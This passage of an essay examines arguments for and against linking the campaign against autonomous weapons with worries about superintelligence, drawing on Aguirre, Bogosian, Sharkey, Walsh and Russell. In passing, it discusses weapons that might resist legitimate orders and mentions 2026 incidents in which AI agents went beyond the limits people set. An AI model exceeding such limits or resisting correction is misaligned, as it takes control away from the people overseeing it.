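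The calculation is right, but it depends on the weapons making nuclear war more likely. Kyle Bogosian, who writes online as kbog and had defended the weapons in *On AI Weapons* (2019), disputed that assumption in the comments on Aguirre's essay. He thought a clash in which few people died would be less likely to escalate. He also pointed out that wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so cutting those deaths by a quarter would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. Bogosian accepted that a 10% rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh that saving, but considered 10% too pessimistic. Neither man had data on how armies of autonomous weapons behave in a crisis, because none had happened.

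Aguirre found a closer parallel with superintelligence in the problem of illegal orders. A soldier can refuse to shoot civilians. A weapon built to refuse such orders might also resist legitimate ones, which researchers on "corrigible" systems are trying to prevent. But if engineers build a weapon that always obeys, they remove an existing obstacle to atrocities. Obedience would make a superintelligence safer but Russell's quadcopters deadlier, so the two concerns overlap here but give engineers opposite goals.

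### Objections from people who worry about AGI

Aguirre also posted his essay on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter named Ben wrote that a weapons treaty would probably do little about either military AI or AGI. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from a project to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services. A treaty about warfare seemed to him a poor tool for controlling such a project. He also feared that negotiating a treaty would use up the goodwill that countries and companies had for any global rules on AI.

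Aguirre doubted that goodwill was limited and expected each agreement to make the next one easier, though he admitted he could be wrong. He conceded more on the other point, writing that work on weapons would be "less relevant and precedent-setting" if AGI came from private companies and armies had only a secondary role. He still wanted to prepare for several possibilities.

Events since then have been closer to what Ben described. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the most capable systems and sell them as commercial services, so rules for AGI would have to bind companies as well as armies. Governments could still take over the leading projects or compete through them, which would make Aguirre's precedent matter more. But there is still no weapons treaty to serve as that precedent, and more than a decade of failure to agree on one may have taught governments that they can't cooperate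 on AI.

Another commenter, Oliver, agreed that the two causes were closely linked but thought this was a reason for caution. The same people, including those at FLI, worked on both. If FLI campaigned against weapons with viral videos and strong rhetoric, and demanded rules that turned out badly, policymakers would be less likely to trust it later about misalignment. Aguirre replied that the treaties on biological weapons and outer space had been almost entirely good for the world. Oliver's worry also applies to the 2015 coverage, because someone who thought the July letter was a foolish prediction of a robot uprising might remember that FLI had hosted it.

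Bogosian objected that a ban on autonomous weapons would be practice for the wrong task. "We don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI", he wrote in a comment on Aguirre's essay, because the aim should be to develop it safely. He had argued in *On AI Weapons* that military projects might produce safety methods others could use, because armies need reliable systems and work under close public scrutiny, though he acknowledged that an arms race would probably increase the risk of a misaligned AGI. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, and that engineers could practise on defensive and non-lethal ones.

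They also disagreed about which treaty to learn from. Bogosian asked whether people had learned much from the landmine ban that would help with AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison. That comparison is only partly encouraging, because the convention had no verification system, and Russell noted in the podcast that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

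### Sharkey and Walsh on superintelligence

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was warning about armed robots years before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots existed. Aarhus University's biographical note *Noel Sharkey* describes him as chair-elect of ICRAC, the robot arms control group. *Danger, danger* (Times Higher Education, 2009) quotes his complaint that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction". He warned people not to mistake advances in speech and face recognition for real intelligence. Sharkey feared that armies would give lethal decisions to machines too stupid to make them, whereas people who fear superintelligence expect machines to become too capable.

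Sharkey rejected that second fear in 2023, when AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, he said that AI posed many dangers but that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". He thought that looking for risks which might never exist distracted people from present problems, such as inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing and job interviews. In BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the statement, said that present and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically" and argued that solving some of today's problems could help with later ones. That is the same kind of reasoning as Aguirre's,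 though Hendrycks was talking about AI in general.

Toby Walsh is a more surprising sceptic, because his article launching the July letter had repeated the warnings of Musk, Hawking and Wozniak. Less than seven months later, he published *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), which examines half a dozen arguments against the singularity, or runaway self-improvement by machines. He also told business leaders in Sydney that machines with full human abilities might take another 50 or 100 years, or might never arrive (CIO, *'Don't worry about existential threat AI might pose'*).

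By 2025 Walsh was writing about the "imminent arrival of smarter artificial intelligence", and welcomed it. Walsh (2025), in *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity*, gave three reasons for not being greatly concerned about superintelligence:

- Intelligence brings wisdom and humility.
- Humanity already has a kind of superintelligence, because people collectively know how to build a nuclear power station although no individual does.
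- Competition, for example between Apple and Samsung, keeps this collective intelligence in check, with some help from governments.

The first reason does not answer the argument about misalignment. Getting better at planning would not teach a robot vacuum cleaner that its owner wanted a clean floor. The third reason conflicts with Aguirre's view that competition makes people neglect safety. It is also in tension with the July letter, whose signatories, including Walsh, thought that competition between military powers would be disastrous. Walsh could reply that armies and phone makers compete under very different rules, and he did say that markets need regulation.

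Before giving his reasons, Walsh also limited his argument to superintelligence without "agency", the ability to act in the world. This set aside a large danger. He considered it very irresponsible to give AI agency over power grids or other critical infrastructure, and he found it troubling that companies such as OpenAI were selling AI agents. After the incidents of 2026, in which such agents went beyond the limits people had set, the danger he set aside looks more important than the case he discussed.

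Mark Bishop, a professor at Goldsmiths in London, took a position between Sharkey's and Hawking's. He was sceptical of Hawking's singularity and Musk's AI demon, but he told TechRadar that arming machines carried "extremely serious dangers – perhaps existential". TechRadar's *Don't rage against the machine* shows that a warning about human survival can concern weapons alone. A headline connecting killer robots with the end of humanity would have fairly summarised Bishop's view, but not the July letter.

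### The case for keeping them apart

People can oppose autonomous weapons without having any view about superintelligence. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argued that these weapons had recently received much less attention than superintelligent AGI, although their danger depended on fewer assumptions about future technology. They wrote that machine learning was already letting armies replace soldiers in many roles, which makes it politically easier to start a war. If campaigners tie this argument to superintelligence, people who doubt superintelligence have an extra reason to reject it.

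In August 2015, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots showed that the case against autonomous weapons did not need the argument about superintelligence. The campaigner's essay in Scientific American never mentioned superintelligence. It described how people might lose control of a war through hacking, accidental escalation and the unpredictable results of machines fighting machines, none of which requires a machine to rebel. It also compared the July letter to the appeal against nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine others issued ten years after Hiroshima.

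*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they could contribute to a wider catastrophe. For swarms to become a global catastrophic risk, according to the paper, drones would have to cost less than a dollar each, defences would have to lag behind, and military powers would have to favour swarms that can kill civilians. AGI would also have to arrive late compared with progress in simpler AI and manufacturing. This last condition makes it harder to treat the two dangers as one, because the worst drone scenario is less likely if AGI comes soon.

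The practical remedies differ more than the talk of precedent suggests. Russell did not think inspectors could enforce a treaty by checking a weapon's software, since an update could turn a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. He wanted the firing circuit to have no physical connection to the onboard computer, and the number of human control stations to match the number of weapons. A country with 100 million weapons and five control stations would clearly be in violation. A misaligned AI's fault is in its software, and it has no firing circuit to disconnect. Inspectors might be able to count the computers companies use to train such systems, but that would be a new method with its own problems.

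The two concerns also require different experts. After Russell gave a BBC Reith Lecture on autonomous weapons, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus agreed that they were dangerous but doubted that small ones were comparable to weapons of mass destruction. In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, he asked for specialists in conflict, international relations and law to be more visible in the debate. If editors and governments classify autonomous weapons as a danger of AI, they are likely to keep consulting computer scientists.

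Linking the two causes could also drive away people who support only one of them. Sharkey and Bishop would be unlikely to join a campaign that required them to fear superintelligence, while Bogosian took the risk of misaligned AGI seriously but thought the campaign against weapons did more harm than good. How often this happens is unclear. The association did not put Walsh off, since he launched his letter with FLI's help, but he had read the text and knew that it was about weapons. The association was probably more of a problem for people who knew the letter only from headlines.

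### The World Economic Forum's introduction

The World Economic Forum published Russell's essay of September 2015 as background to its session "What if: machines outsmart us all?" According to the introduction, the essay addressed the question "what if machine intelligence advances beyond the control of its creators?" The next sentence is about lethal autonomous weapons, and the question does not come up again. Russell ended by describing millions of insect-sized robots that would leave humans "utterly defenceless". But terrorists and dictators would be sending them, so the robots would still be under human control.

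The introduction refers to Russell in the third person, so the organisers probably wrote it. They may simply have had a session on one subject and an essay on another. Still, journalists were not the only people who put the two concerns together without explanation, since the essay appeared under the name of Russell, who understood both well, at a conference that had no need for a sensational headline.

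Aguirre's sentence about a "dry-run, and precedent" also joins the two concerns, but it treats weapons and AGI as different things and gives a reason why governing one would help with the other. Ben could therefore reply that AGI might come from a company, and Aguirre could admit that this would weaken his case. The Forum's introduction gives no reason that readers could dispute, so they have to work out for themselves how armed drones relate to machines that outsmart their makers. The easiest guess, that the drones will turn on everyone, is wrong.

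Reporters covering the July letter could have cited an argument linking the two concerns, such as the one Russell raised in Geneva that April when he asked about arming AI that people might later fail to control. They could then have added that the letter itself was only about weapons.
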